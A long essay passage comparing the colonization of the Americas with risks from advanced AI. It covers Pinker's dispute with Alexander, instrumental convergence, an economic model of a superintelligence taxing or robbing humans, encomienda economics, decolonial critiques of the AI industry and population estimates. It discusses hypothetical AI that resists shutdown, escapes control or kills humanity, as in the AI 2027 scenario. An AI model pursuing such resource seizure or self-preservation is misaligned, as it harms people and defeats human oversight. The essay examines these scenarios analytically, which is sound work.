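The defence doesn't cover everything. At Humboldt Bay, in northern California, a secret league of settlers killed sleeping villagers with hatchets in February 1860, and many of the dead were women and children who were not in anyone's way. Hatred made it easy to find volunteers for such killings, and it also made them hard to convict. The AI writers explicitly don't assume that an AI would hate people, so the deaths that depended on hatred aren't evidence for their argument.

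The Spanish crown is a problem for both sides, because both assume a single stronger party that either cares or doesn't. Charles V wanted to limit the harm, and had the law, the Church and eventually an army behind him. He backed down because the colonists held Peru and he needed its revenue. His successors issued good laws, but the colonists' livelihoods depended on breaking them. The corresponding worry about AI is that a developer or a government might sincerely want a safe system and still be unable to restrain the people, or the other systems, that profit from an unsafe one. Dependence on the revenue would be as much of an obstacle as it was for the crown, but distance would be less of one, since a developer can check on a system in seconds, whereas a letter took months to reach Lima.

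The vaccinations also bear on the argument between Christiano and Soares over whether an AI that cared about humans a little would spare them. Jackson's government did care a little about the Indians. Congress voted $12,000 to vaccinate them, two years after voting $500,000 to remove them. The government paid for vaccine, which was cheap, but would not give up Georgia, which was valuable. This fits Christiano's view, but it is not reassuring about cases where sparing people means giving up more.

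## The case that AI is not like a colonizing people

Other critics don't dispute the history but argue that an AI system would not resemble the colonists. They say that colonists wanted power because evolution had made them want it, and that nobody had trained them to benefit the people they were about to meet. Economists add that a party that takes from others will look after them if it plans far enough ahead.

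### Intelligence and the wish to rule

Steven Pinker called the comparison with conquest an error in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an excerpt, Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he says that humans have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, so people expect a superintelligent AI to do the same to us. Pinker thinks this confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence finds new ways to reach a goal but doesn't supply the goal. Human goals came from natural selection, a competitive process that combined reasoning with urges to beat rivals and accumulate resources. Pinker argues that engineers don't have to include those urges in an AI. They could instead build something like the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves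 for people to eat.

Pinker is right that intelligence alone doesn't make anyone a conquistador, and for that reason much of the history doesn't apply to AI. Bernal Díaz, who fought under Cortés, wrote that he and his companions had gone to serve God and the king and to get rich. An encomienda could make a farmer's son the lord of a village. An AI system has no obvious use for such rank, and no obvious equivalent of the hatred behind the killings at Humboldt Bay.

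Defenders reply that the argument about side effects requires only that an AI have a use for more resources, not that it wish to dominate. Almost any goal also gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can achieve nothing afterwards. Very different goals therefore lead to the same intermediate aims, a pattern AI researchers call instrumental convergence. In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker ridiculed the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence.

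Pinker had considered harm without domination, though. One example in his 2018 book, similar to Hawking's anthill, is an AI that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam, without caring about the people who drown. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require humans who can design an all-powerful machine but would give it control of everything without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what its instructions meant. He considers interpreting a speaker's intent and balancing conflicting goals part of intelligence.

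This is a good answer to stories about misunderstanding, but Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something weakens it as an answer to indifference. A system might understand that the townspeople want to live and still not want it for them, much as the colonists understood Montesinos without sharing his concern. Skill at balancing goals also doesn't protect the town unless its safety is one of those goals.

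The argument revived in autumn 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI consumes our bodies to make paperclips. Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), first addresses Pinker's separate complaint that people treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. Alexander says he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that some later model will be more intelligent than humans. He adds that Pinker kept doubting that the models would improve much, and that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about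 the equations of fluid flow. His reply is convincing about AI systems' future abilities but does not settle what goals they will have.

Pinker's next response, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which nearly everyone dies. For about three months, an AI called Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around the humans, then finds them "too much of an impediment" and releases biological weapons. Consensus-1 behaves like the settlers in Wolfe's theory, who want land and find people living on it, and has no lust for domination. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. A satire of the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), quotes Pinker dismissing such odds as "moods with decimal points" and observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments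 to regulate it rather than ban it.

A more serious objection to the defenders' reply is that the concept of instrumental convergence is itself flawed. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo 2026) argues that nobody has defined the term clearly enough to test it, that it belongs to a class of armchair predictions with a very poor record, and that it poorly describes how actual AI systems behave. If this is right, defenders can't assume that nearly any goal would lead an AI to try to seize resources.

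The side-effect argument may hold even if most AI systems want little, because it requires only that some powerful systems want a great deal or that a great many systems each want a little. The settlement of North America fits the second case, since most settlers wanted only a farm.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez accepts that a powerful AI might not care about us but argues that we would probably be fine. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* looks at how creatures with different aims and unequal power get along in nature. Some cooperate. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. Humans could exterminate bees but need them to pollinate crops. Other creatures avoid each other,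 as swimmers and jellyfish mostly do. Most often the stronger party ignores the weaker one. Brennan-Marquez imagines plankton intellectuals around 10,000 BC warning of the rise of humanity, and thinks the other plankton would have been foolish to organize their lives around the warning.

He argues that catastrophe makes up a tiny share of all these relationships and that greater capability doesn't change the odds by itself. An AI that could easily destroy us could also easily avoid us, find another source of energy or pay us to do something useful. He grants that indifference can destroy, as it has destroyed many rainforest species. Human civilization might be doomed if an AI decided to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere for an experiment, but we might never notice an AI that wanted to master the game of Go.

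His way of counting is flawed. By the same method, relations between Europeans and the peoples of the Americas would count as almost entirely peaceful before 1492. Apart from some skirmishes with the Norse around the year 1000, neither had harmed the other for thousands of years, because they had almost no contact until Europeans learned to cross the ocean regularly.

The argument about capability has a similar gap. It works for an agent choosing between fighting and avoiding, but nobody chooses collateral damage, and its extent depends on how much the stronger party is doing and where. People with stone axes ignored plankton and did them no harm, but industrial societies that also ignore them are making the oceans more acidic, which some shell-building species tolerate badly. The bee example is not entirely reassuring either. People look after only a handful of the about 20,000 bee species,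 and many of the others are losing the places where they nest and feed.

Brennan-Marquez shows that indifference isn't always lethal. The harm from an indifferent AI would depend on how much it used up of what we need.

### Colonists whom nobody trained

The Taíno could not raise the colonists from childhood, test them on a small island and keep correcting them until they behaved, but developers do something like this with AI systems. Pinker expects them to continue, since people develop any technology in steps, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. He quotes Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers just say they build bridges, without adding that the bridges don't fall down. Since Russell co-wrote the 2014 warning with Hawking, his remark is better read as describing how AI research ought to work.

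If training works, the argument from the Americas loses a premise. The Spaniards acted as they did because they wanted gold, and developers would have given the AI different goals. A well-meaning system could still do unforeseen harm, as kind visitors did by spreading smallpox. And a system that reliably does what its makers want would harm people if its makers wanted it to.

Researchers disagree about how well training has to work. MIRI expects today's methods to give a superintelligence the wrong goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), thinks that an AI with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Developers could then limit what such systems can do and use their labour to make the next generation safer. This plan has to succeed with each generation in turn, but it doesn't require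 any of them to be perfect.

Rulers have sometimes trained their own dangerous servants. In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought hundreds of boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea and raised them in barracks on an island in the Nile to be cavalrymen loyal to him. They were loyal to him, but within months of his death in 1249 they murdered his son, who was passing them over in favour of his own men. These slave soldiers, the Mamluks, ruled Egypt until 1517. The sultan had watched them for years, but he could not have observed how they would treat his heir after he died. The Ottoman janissaries, whom sultans also took as boys and trained, served for more than two centuries before they killed a sultan in 1622, so imperfect training can work for a long time.

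Developers have advantages that al-Salih lacked. They can test a system in thousands of invented situations, including ones in which its makers appear to have lost control. A capable system may notice that they are invented, however. Developers also don't have to start with a warrior. Brennan-Marquez cites Ben Garfinkel's point that AI training, unlike evolution, usually involves little or no competition for resources, so a badly trained system may turn out strange rather than aggressive.

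Unreliable training could leave people worse off than the Taíno were in one respect. The colonists on Hispaniola varied, and a few, like Montesinos and Las Casas, spoke out against the rest. Copies of an AI model all have the same training, so a flaw that gets past the tests is likely to be in every copy.

### A raider and a tax collector

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that people might survive even if training fails completely. His model, first posted in November 2025, uses most of the pessimists' assumptions: the superintelligence gives human welfare no weight, wants more resources, and is stronger than we are. Humans own the zinc it needs to make paperclips, so it can either buy the zinc or steal it.

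Thompson then removes humanity's protections one at a time. In the first case, governments can still punish the AI, for instance by cutting its electricity or computing power. The AI buys the zinc as long as the threat is credible, which means that punishing a theft must leave humans better off than tolerating it. In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so it has a reason to take only part.

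In the third case, people face a single all-powerful AI and have nowhere to go. They are now protected only by the AI's interest in getting zinc from them next year as well. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared a roving bandit, who steals everything and moves on, with one who stays and rules. People who expect to lose everything stop producing, so the settled bandit gets more by taking a regular share and leaving them a reason to work. Olson called the settled bandit's stake in what people produce an encompassing interest.

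Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, and *s* the small amount it can take in each later year from people who have little left and no reason to make more. Let *T* be what it gets each year from a tax. Finally, let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and stealing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI therefore taxes when

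*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is the extra amount it would gain today by stealing, and the left-hand side is the discounted value of the output that theft would destroy.

A village might produce 100 units a year. A raider could seize 90 of them now but only 10 in each later year, whereas a tax collector could take 40 every year. With these invented numbers, the formula gives a threshold of 50/80, or 0.625.

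| Value of next year's unit today | Taxing forever | Taking everything | Better for the taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 90 | Take everything |
| 0.5 | 80 | 100 | Take everything |
| 0.625 | 107 | 107 | No difference |
| 0.9 | 400 | 180 | Tax |

A raider who will never come back places no value on what it could take next year (*δ* = 0), so it takes everything now. A taker who values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit today more than doubles its gains by taxing the villagers instead, though it cares no more about them than the raider does.

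Thompson describes another protection against an AI that has only one chance to steal. People can refuse to make more zinc than they need to survive. That leaves no surplus to steal, so a reasonably patient AI would pay in advance for more to be made. The idea comes from Peter Leeson's study of traders who dealt with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions together: humans can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. He therefore warns against a proposal to build AIs that care only about the short term. Its supporters hope that such systems would have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down, but in his model their impatience gives them an incentive to steal rather than trade.

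He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But how much it values next year's zinc also depends on what it could do with zinc now. In the village example, if its own factories grow by more than 60 percent a year, even an immortal AI does better to take everything now and invest it. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark made the same point about whales, which breed so slowly that someone who owned them all might profit most by killing every one and banking the money. An AI whose machines build more machines could get a much higher return than a bank offers.

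### Why colonists used up the people they needed

Hispaniola is hard to reconcile with this theory, because the colonists depended on Taíno labour and so had a reason to keep the Taíno alive. Yet an attempted count in 1514 found only 26,000 Taíno, and perhaps 5,000 were left by 1550, according to W. W. Norton's *The Americas Join the Global Web*. Disease can't be the whole explanation. *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (Livi‐Bacci, 2006) notes that people who saw the decline across Spanish America also blamed forced labour, overwork and the disruption of ordinary life.

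Two of Thompson's three conditions held for most of the Taíno. They had little chance of escaping an island, and the Spaniards put down their revolts. One exception was a leader named Enriquillo, who took his followers into the mountains in 1519 and fought so well that the crown made peace with him in 1533 and recognized their freedom.

The Taíno also tried withholding what they produced. According to Las Casas, in the 1490s many of them stopped planting crops, hoping the Spaniards would starve or leave. The Spaniards went hungry but seized what food there was, and a great many Taíno died in the famine. Thompson's strike fails against someone who can seize the workers themselves. *Encomienda and Hacienda* traces the Caribbean encomienda to a grant of labour, to which the crown only later added the idea of tribute. Thompson does consider enslavement, and argues that an owner would feed, heal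 and educate his slaves if that made them produce more, but this argument depends on the owner being patient.

The rules of the encomienda gave grant holders, or encomenderos, little financial reason to keep their workers alive past the end of a grant. Batchelder and Sanchez (2013) point out in *The encomienda and the optimizing imperialist* that the first grants in a new colony usually lasted three to five years. The holder could not sell or mortgage his grant, and in practice nobody held him responsible for how many people were still alive when it ended. An encomendero who worked people to death lost nothing he would otherwise have kept, whereas a slave owner who did so lost their resale value.

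In the village example, a colonist who values next year's unit at 0.9 but has a one-in-three chance of losing his grant each year should value it at only 0.6. That is below the threshold, so he strips the village. A colonist who knows he has exactly three years does best to tax the village for two years and take everything in the third. Colonists repeatedly asked the crown for permanent grants, sometimes offering substantial sums, but it refused.

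The crown's refusal to make the grants permanent is puzzling, because it could expect to profit from the colonies for longer than anyone else taking from them. Yeager (1995), in *Encomienda or Slavery*, argues that the crown knowingly gave up revenue, partly to secure its own rule and partly because it disliked slavery. Batchelder and Sanchez think the crown gained, because Spain had to defend its colonies against other European powers, and a populous colony was a richer prize. Gold could be shipped to Spain, where the crown could guard it more cheaply. Temporary grants encouraged colonists to extract gold quickly at the expense of the population, and as the population fell, the crown limited the work colonists could demand.

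Yeager's account seems more likely. Batchelder and Sanchez assume that the crown was maximizing its wealth and then show that its policy can be made to fit that assumption, but Charles V's retreat after the revolt in Peru looks more like improvisation. Neither account is reassuring. If Yeager is right, the crown sacrificed its subjects' output to keep potential rivals weak, even though it had a lasting stake in that output. If Batchelder and Sanchez are right, the crown was patient but still used people up because it preferred another form of wealth.

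Competition among the colonists made things worse. In Thompson's model, rival takers protect people only because people can move to the one that takes least. Officials assigned the Taíno to encomenderos, so they couldn't choose. When many takers have weak claims to the same people, each expects the others to take whatever he leaves. Thompson accepts that none of them has an encompassing interest in that case, meaning a large enough stake in the people's prosperity to limit what he takes.

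Being able to replace workers further weakened the colonists' stake in keeping them alive. Suppose a colonist can restock his stripped village with workers for 30 units. He then makes 60 a year by stripping and restocking it, compared with 40 by taxing it, so he will prefer stripping however patient he is. Batchelder and Sanchez name slaves and free labourers as the main substitutes for encomienda workers in the mines. African slavery explains how the colony outlived the Taíno, but it came too late to explain most of their deaths, because the crown licensed large shipments direct from Africa only in 1518. The captives that raiders brought from the Bahamas fit the dates better.

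The theory fits the mainland better. Grants there usually passed to one heir before they lapsed. In Mexico the crown gradually took them over, restricted forced labour and replaced lump sums from whole villages with a tax on each person. Large Indigenous communities survived in central Mexico and the Andes, and in Mexico their numbers began to grow again in the seventeenth century, after a century of terrible losses. But these populations had also been far larger to begin with, so the tax system explains only part of their survival.

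### When the taker wants only the land

An encompassing interest protects people only if they produce something the taker wants. Georgia didn't want the Cherokee to work for it. In the village example, if the empty land would yield the taker 60 units a year, the taker would gain more by removing the villagers than by collecting a tax of 40, and a patient taker would have even more reason to remove them.

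Thompson replies that a superintelligence would still find humans useful. Even if it could make zinc better than we can, it would leave the zinc to us because its computing power would have better uses, such as designing spacecraft. This is what economists call comparative advantage, and it implies that people would have something to do, but not that their work would be worth the cost of keeping them alive. American farms and cities had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do some jobs, but few of those jobs earned enough to cover the cost of hay and pasture.

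People who have nothing to sell can still make themselves hard to rob. In *Raid or Trade*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) modelled the American frontier as a choice between fighting for land and bargaining for it. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that their model predicts more fighting when fighting gets easier for one side. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the United States made far more treaties with Indians than it fought battles against them in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. Anderson and McChesney attribute this change to the standing army that the government created for its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Before that, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia.

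This supports Thompson's point about credible punishment, though a treaty isn't always a bargain. Many of the treaties from the 1830s were removal treaties, which Indigenous leaders signed because they expected something worse if they refused.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He writes that it would have little reason to steal from us but might do enormous damage as a by-product of its other activities. People could then pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more if the damage were greater. But it is hard to see what they could offer a system that needs nothing they have. Even an AI that does want something from people may refuse to settle for part of it if it can take everything. In 1834 the Cherokee principal chief, John Ross, offered to give up some of the nation's land if the United States would protect the rest. Andrew Jackson's government refused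 and insisted on all of it.

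## The case that the comparison assigns the roles wrongly

Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and Thompson all put humanity on one side of the comparison and AI on the other. *The Silicon Conquistadors*, published by E-International Relations, does the same. It describes the ships of AI nearing our shores and says we are as vulnerable as the Aztecs or the Māori. Other writers agree that colonialism is the right history to look at, but think companies and states are the colonizers and AI is one of their tools. A few have begun to ask whether AI might be the exploited party.

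Much of the disagreement is about whom the word "we" includes. Wertheim (2026), in *Who says ‘we’ white man?*, takes her title from an old joke in which hostile warriors surround the Lone Ranger and his Native companion, Tonto. When the Ranger says "we" are in trouble, Tonto asks whom he means by "we". Wertheim criticizes, among other things, Pax Silica, a consortium led by the US State Department that hopes to build an enormous data centre in the Philippines as its first project. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, and the United States ruled it for nearly fifty years after that. Filipinos may have as much to fear from a superintelligence as Californians do, but they have had much less say in whether anyone builds one.

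### Elections, contracts and data

In *Decolonial AI*, Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac of DeepMind and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford use "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They look for such patterns in automated decisions that extend old discrimination, firms that take advantage of people with few protections, and international rules that a few rich countries write for everyone. In 2019, for example, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a G20 declaration on data flows because they thought it ignored their interests.

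Mohamed, Png and Isaac's clearest case is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. It tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because both countries had weaker data protection laws than Britain, and it meant to use them later in American and British elections. They call this "ethics dumping", which means doing abroad what the rules would prevent at home. The order of events doesn't quite fit, since Kenya voted nine months after the United States did in 2016, but the complaint about weak laws doesn't depend on the order. A company caused this harm through disregard, without anyone there needing to hate Nigerians.

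The communications scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias mean the word "colonialism" literally. *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (Couldry and Mejias, 2026) reduces it to a drive to seize assets around the world for the benefit of an elite, and a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. Their main current example is the training of language models on almost everything that writers, musicians, artists and filmmakers have produced. Pope Leo XIV also used the word in a 2026 encyclical to describe the power of the AI industry.

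Couldry and Mejias's favourite historical parallel is the Requerimiento, a text that Spanish expeditions had to read aloud to Indigenous people from 1513 onwards. It told them to accept the Church and the Spanish crown or face war and enslavement, and said the consequences would be their own fault. Most listeners understood none of it. Couldry and Mejias see the same sham consent when someone clicks "accept" under pages of terms and conditions.

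The historian Quinn Slobodian thinks the parallel between colonial subjects and technology users is strained. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, he writes that people could hardly miss being under colonial rule, whereas users often need someone to tell them that a company is harvesting their data. Users also get something they enjoy in return, and more than half of Americans own a stake in the technology companies, if only through a pension fund. Slobodian suggests that such people are less like natives than like creoles, who were partly exploited and partly beneficiaries. He adds that real empires depended on local intermediaries and on trade, which accounts of pure plunder leave out. Tlaxcala, which helped create New Spain, is an example of such an intermediary.

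Couldry and Mejias reply that they don't deny that capitalism still organizes the world, and are tracing how colonialism led to its present form. This more modest claim is easier to defend. People who refused the Requerimiento could expect an attack, whereas refusing an app's terms usually means losing the app. Novelists still have their books after a model is trained on them, but a Cherokee farmer could not plant a field that Georgia had given to someone else.

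Taking data looks more like the tribute that encomenderos collected than like the settlement of Georgia, because the companies want people to go on writing and clicking. By Thompson's reasoning, that gives people some protection, but less if a company uses their writing to build a system that can write in their place.

### Workers in Kenya, water in Chile

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares OpenAI and its rivals to empires that use other people's labour and resources to grow. Daily Maverick (2025) summarizes her best-known case, in which OpenAI outsourced the reading and labelling of thousands of graphic descriptions to workers in Kenya who earned barely more than the minimum wage. Time reported in 2023 that the workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid the contractor $12.50. One worker, Mophat Okinyi, told the Guardian that he read up to 700 passages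 a day, many about sexual violence.

This was not slavery by the definition Reséndez uses for the Spanish colonies, because no one took the workers from their homes by force and they could quit. *Decolonial AI* concedes that such jobs bring income and flexibility as well as low pay and poor safeguards. But the argument doesn't need an analogy, because the jobs have a direct historical link to colonialism. OpenAI needed people who read English well and would work for very little, and Nairobi has many of them partly because Britain ruled Kenya until 1963.

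Hao's evidence on water is weaker. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) found that a key figure for a data centre in Chile was about a thousand times too high. By his calculation, the centre would use about a fifth as much water as a nearby city of 88,000 people. Masley later commended Hao for addressing the main errors he had found.

A fifth of a city's water is still a lot in a drought, and the complaint about data centres' water use doesn't depend on Hao. The architect Marina Otero Verzier, who worked with residents of Quilicura, on the edge of Santiago, reports in Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* that data centres there, including one of Google's, have drawn their cooling water from the local wetlands. In Cerrillos, another part of Santiago, opponents challenged the permit for a planned Google data centre in court, which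 nobody on Hispaniola could have done to a gold mine. The court partly revoked the permit in 2024, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

### What is wrong with "first contact"

Hawking's remark about Columbus compared humans to the Native Americans. In 2018, four scholars of Indigenous studies told a group of astronomers that the astronomers were more like Columbus.

The astronomers worked on Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million search for signals from extraterrestrial civilizations, and had asked several groups from other disciplines what scientists should know before making contact. Atalay, Lempert and colleagues (2021) answered in *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement* that the search was immoral as it stood, because it had no clear statement of how it would protect whomever it found. They asked the astronomers to state that all life has a right to refuse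 contact, and that whoever seeks contact is responsible for protecting the others from "contagions, influence, and societal interruption".

The scholars also objected to the phrase "advanced civilizations". They wrote that a society good at long-range signalling isn't necessarily advanced at anything else, and that the habit of ranking whole peoples on one scale comes from colonialism. William Lempert, an anthropologist in the group, pointed out that nearly all Western science fiction about aliens involves settlers or plunderers, and called this a projection. David Shorter suggested thinking of contact as a long phase rather than a single day. In the past, peoples often watched and listened to each other for some time before they met.

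The astronomers seem to have taken in little of this. Shorter and TallBear (2021), in *An Introduction to Settler Science and the Ethics of Contact*, describe people rolling their eyes, talking over the speakers and looking at their phones. When the video link failed in one direction, three of the scholars thought they were speaking privately. Lempert, who was in the room, asked the audience to cut the feed, but the audience kept listening. Breakthrough Listen's researchers did not respond to Undark's questions about the meeting for *Decolonizing the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* (2022).

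Several of these points apply to AI. The Spaniards had ships, steel and practice but were not more intelligent than the Aztecs, so the conquest of Mexico is not evidence of what a gap in intelligence does. Defenders of the analogy can answer that a superintelligence would by definition be better at nearly everything, but then the conquest only illustrates their argument and is not evidence for it. Lempert's charge of projection resembles Pinker's, and defenders would give it the same reply.

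Other parts of the statement support the concern about AI. The archaeologist Sonya Atalay, who is Anishinaabe, wrote "Intent ≠ impact" and warned that good intentions without careful thought about consequences had been disastrous before. The demand for a right to refuse applies more strongly to AI developers than to astronomers, because developers could ask the public, while no one has found any aliens to ask.

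The contact story also tends to end with the defeat, which treats the history of Indigenous peoples as finished and uses it as a warning for others. Kim TallBear, another of the four, is a citizen of the Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate, a Dakota nation that still governs itself. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that the reservation promised to the Muscogee after their removal to Oklahoma had never legally ceased to exist, and it includes most of Tulsa.

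Using a catastrophe as a warning doesn't have to insult the survivors, and the working group's own statement cites the disease, death and destruction that followed contact. But a writer who stops at 1521 or 1838 leaves out useful evidence about what people did afterwards with treaties, lawsuits and alliances. That evidence would not help against extinction, but it is the part of the history most worth studying if the danger from AI is a long loss of power.

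### Machines as the exploited party

In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, the historian Dagomar Degroot (2026) accepts that AI may be dangerous and asks what people might owe it. He suggests that machines are becoming so capable that the way people exploit them has disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism. He leaves open whether language models think. They plainly have intelligence if it is only the ability to do cognitive tasks, but they can't have it if it requires a living, evolved body. He notes that researchers can find patterns inside the models that correspond to particular concepts, much as they find patterns of activity in a brain. He wants us to take the colonial echoes seriously even if machines never think as people do.

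Degroot recommends that developers stop treating alignment as a way to enslave machines and instead use it to help the machines understand what, or perhaps who, they are. He also recommends that humanity adapt to the machines' needs. He thinks this could give humans a bright future in a world they share with more capable minds.

The history partly supports him. Sepúlveda argued that the Indians were naturally inferior at a time when Spaniards were living off their labour. Wolfe showed that American racial categories depended on what whites wanted from each group. Companies that sell the work of AI systems would lose a great deal if those systems had claims of their own, which is a reason to be wary of the companies' judgement on whether they do.

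But the Taíno had lives and purposes before any Spaniard arrived, and it was clear that a Taíno miner wanted to go home. Developers shape both what an AI system pursues and how it describes itself, so what it says about its own wants proves little either way. It is also unclear what a machine needs. If its needs include ever more electricity and computing power, adapting to them would mean giving up the resources that people fear losing.

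James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, takes almost the opposite view from Degroot. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), he calls for a strict immigration policy for machine minds, because people have no obligation to create beings that will replace or govern them. Even a kind ruler whom we could not understand would still rule us. He also objects to the "oligarchs" who are building such minds. Not building them would avoid Degroot's problem too, since nobody can exploit a being that was never created.

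### Sharing attention and laws

All these worries can be justified at once. The Taíno suffered from both the gold mines and the Spaniards' runaway pigs. Similarly, a company might underpay Kenyan workers who help build a system that later escapes its control.

Couldry now holds both views. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), he writes that recent fears of losing control "were not hype". He cites a warning by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Couldry thinks this alone is reason enough to stop developing such systems, and he blames the pursuit of profit for companies' failure to stop. Profit may well explain the hurry, but it doesn't explain the technical problem, because a publicly owned laboratory would also have to work out how to give a system the intended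 goals.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how corporate power could lead to a loss of human control without any machine rebelling. It argues that economies and states have served people fairly well because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces human labour, that need disappears. Firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, and the winners use their wealth to influence politics and culture. The companies that Hao and Couldry criticize would then have moved most of humanity from the position of people whose labour someone wants towards that of the Cherokee.

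Worries about superintelligence and about AI's immediate harms do compete for attention. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), a RealClearBooks excerpt of an essay from Noema magazine, complains that superintelligence has "colonized our collective imagination". *Decolonial AI* (2020) was milder, calling the safety of very advanced AI a critical issue but objecting that early guidelines ignored whose values counted and who would suffer first. The public may be able to worry about both. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 that, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about existential risks from AI did not make people less concerned about its immediate harms. A legislature has less capacity to address both, since it may pass only one AI law in several years.

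The sharper conflicts are over policy. The Kenyan workers were labelling violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep it out of ChatGPT. The filter made the product safer for users, but the labelling harmed the workers. If Degroot is right, some safety tests may wrong the machines, particularly tests that deceive a system about its situation to find out how it behaves. Licensing only a handful of developers would make AI easier to monitor, but would also entrench the companies that Hao calls empires. Slobodian would rather see poorer countries build their own digital capacity, as Brazil is trying to do, but that would leave a safety regulator with more developers to monitor.

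A halt to the largest training runs might satisfy Couldry, Hughes and Yudkowsky for different reasons. Countries that are behind in AI would have grounds to object, because a halt would preserve the existing leaders' advantage. India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968 on much the same grounds, because the treaty lets the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons.

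## How many people died, and what killed them

Writers on every side of the comparison accept that the Indigenous population of the Americas fell by about 90 percent. Whether that counts as unwitting harm depends on how many people lived there in 1492 and what killed them. Scholars have argued over both questions for about a century.

### Sixty million people, more or less

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) produced the best-known recent estimate of how many people lived in the Americas before Europeans arrived. They needed it for *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, a study of whether the loss of so many farmers had changed the climate. They collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, including Mexico, the Inca territory and Amazonia, and kept all of them without judging their quality. They then added up every possible combination of regional figures,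 about twenty billion billion billion sums. The median total was 60.5 million people, and the middle half of the totals fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million.

That range is probably too narrow. The method treats the regional estimates as independent, but scholars who count low in one region usually count low in the others. Ángel Rosenblat, who distrusted the early Spanish figures, gave some of the lowest estimates for Mexico, Central America and Amazonia. Henry Dobyns, who believed epidemics had emptied whole provinces before any Spaniard counted them, gave some of the highest for Mexico and Central America. Adding a low figure for Mexico to a high one for Peru gives a moderate total that neither man would have accepted. Rosenblat's total was about 13 million and Dobyns's about 112 million. Massimo Livi Bacci (2005), in *La catastrofe non era un destino*, suggests 30 or 40 million. Book and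 Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) puts the disagreement at a factor of 20.

The estimate of how many people survived rests on less evidence. Koch and colleagues found only seven regional estimates for the early seventeenth century, too few to combine in the same way, so they used the median of the published totals for 1600, which was six million. A fall from 60.5 million to six million is 90 percent. If Livi Bacci is right that there were 30 or 40 million people in 1492 and fewer than ten million in the early 1600s, the fall could have been nearer 70 or 75 percent, which would still be among the worst in history.

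Koch and colleagues estimate that the survivors stopped farming about 56 million hectares, an area roughly the size of France. Trees grew back and took up enough carbon to lower atmospheric carbon dioxide by about 3.5 parts per million. Antarctic ice cores show a fall of 7 to 10 parts per million, with the lowest point in the early 1600s. After adding feedbacks and changes in land use elsewhere, the team could explain 47 to 67 percent of that fall.

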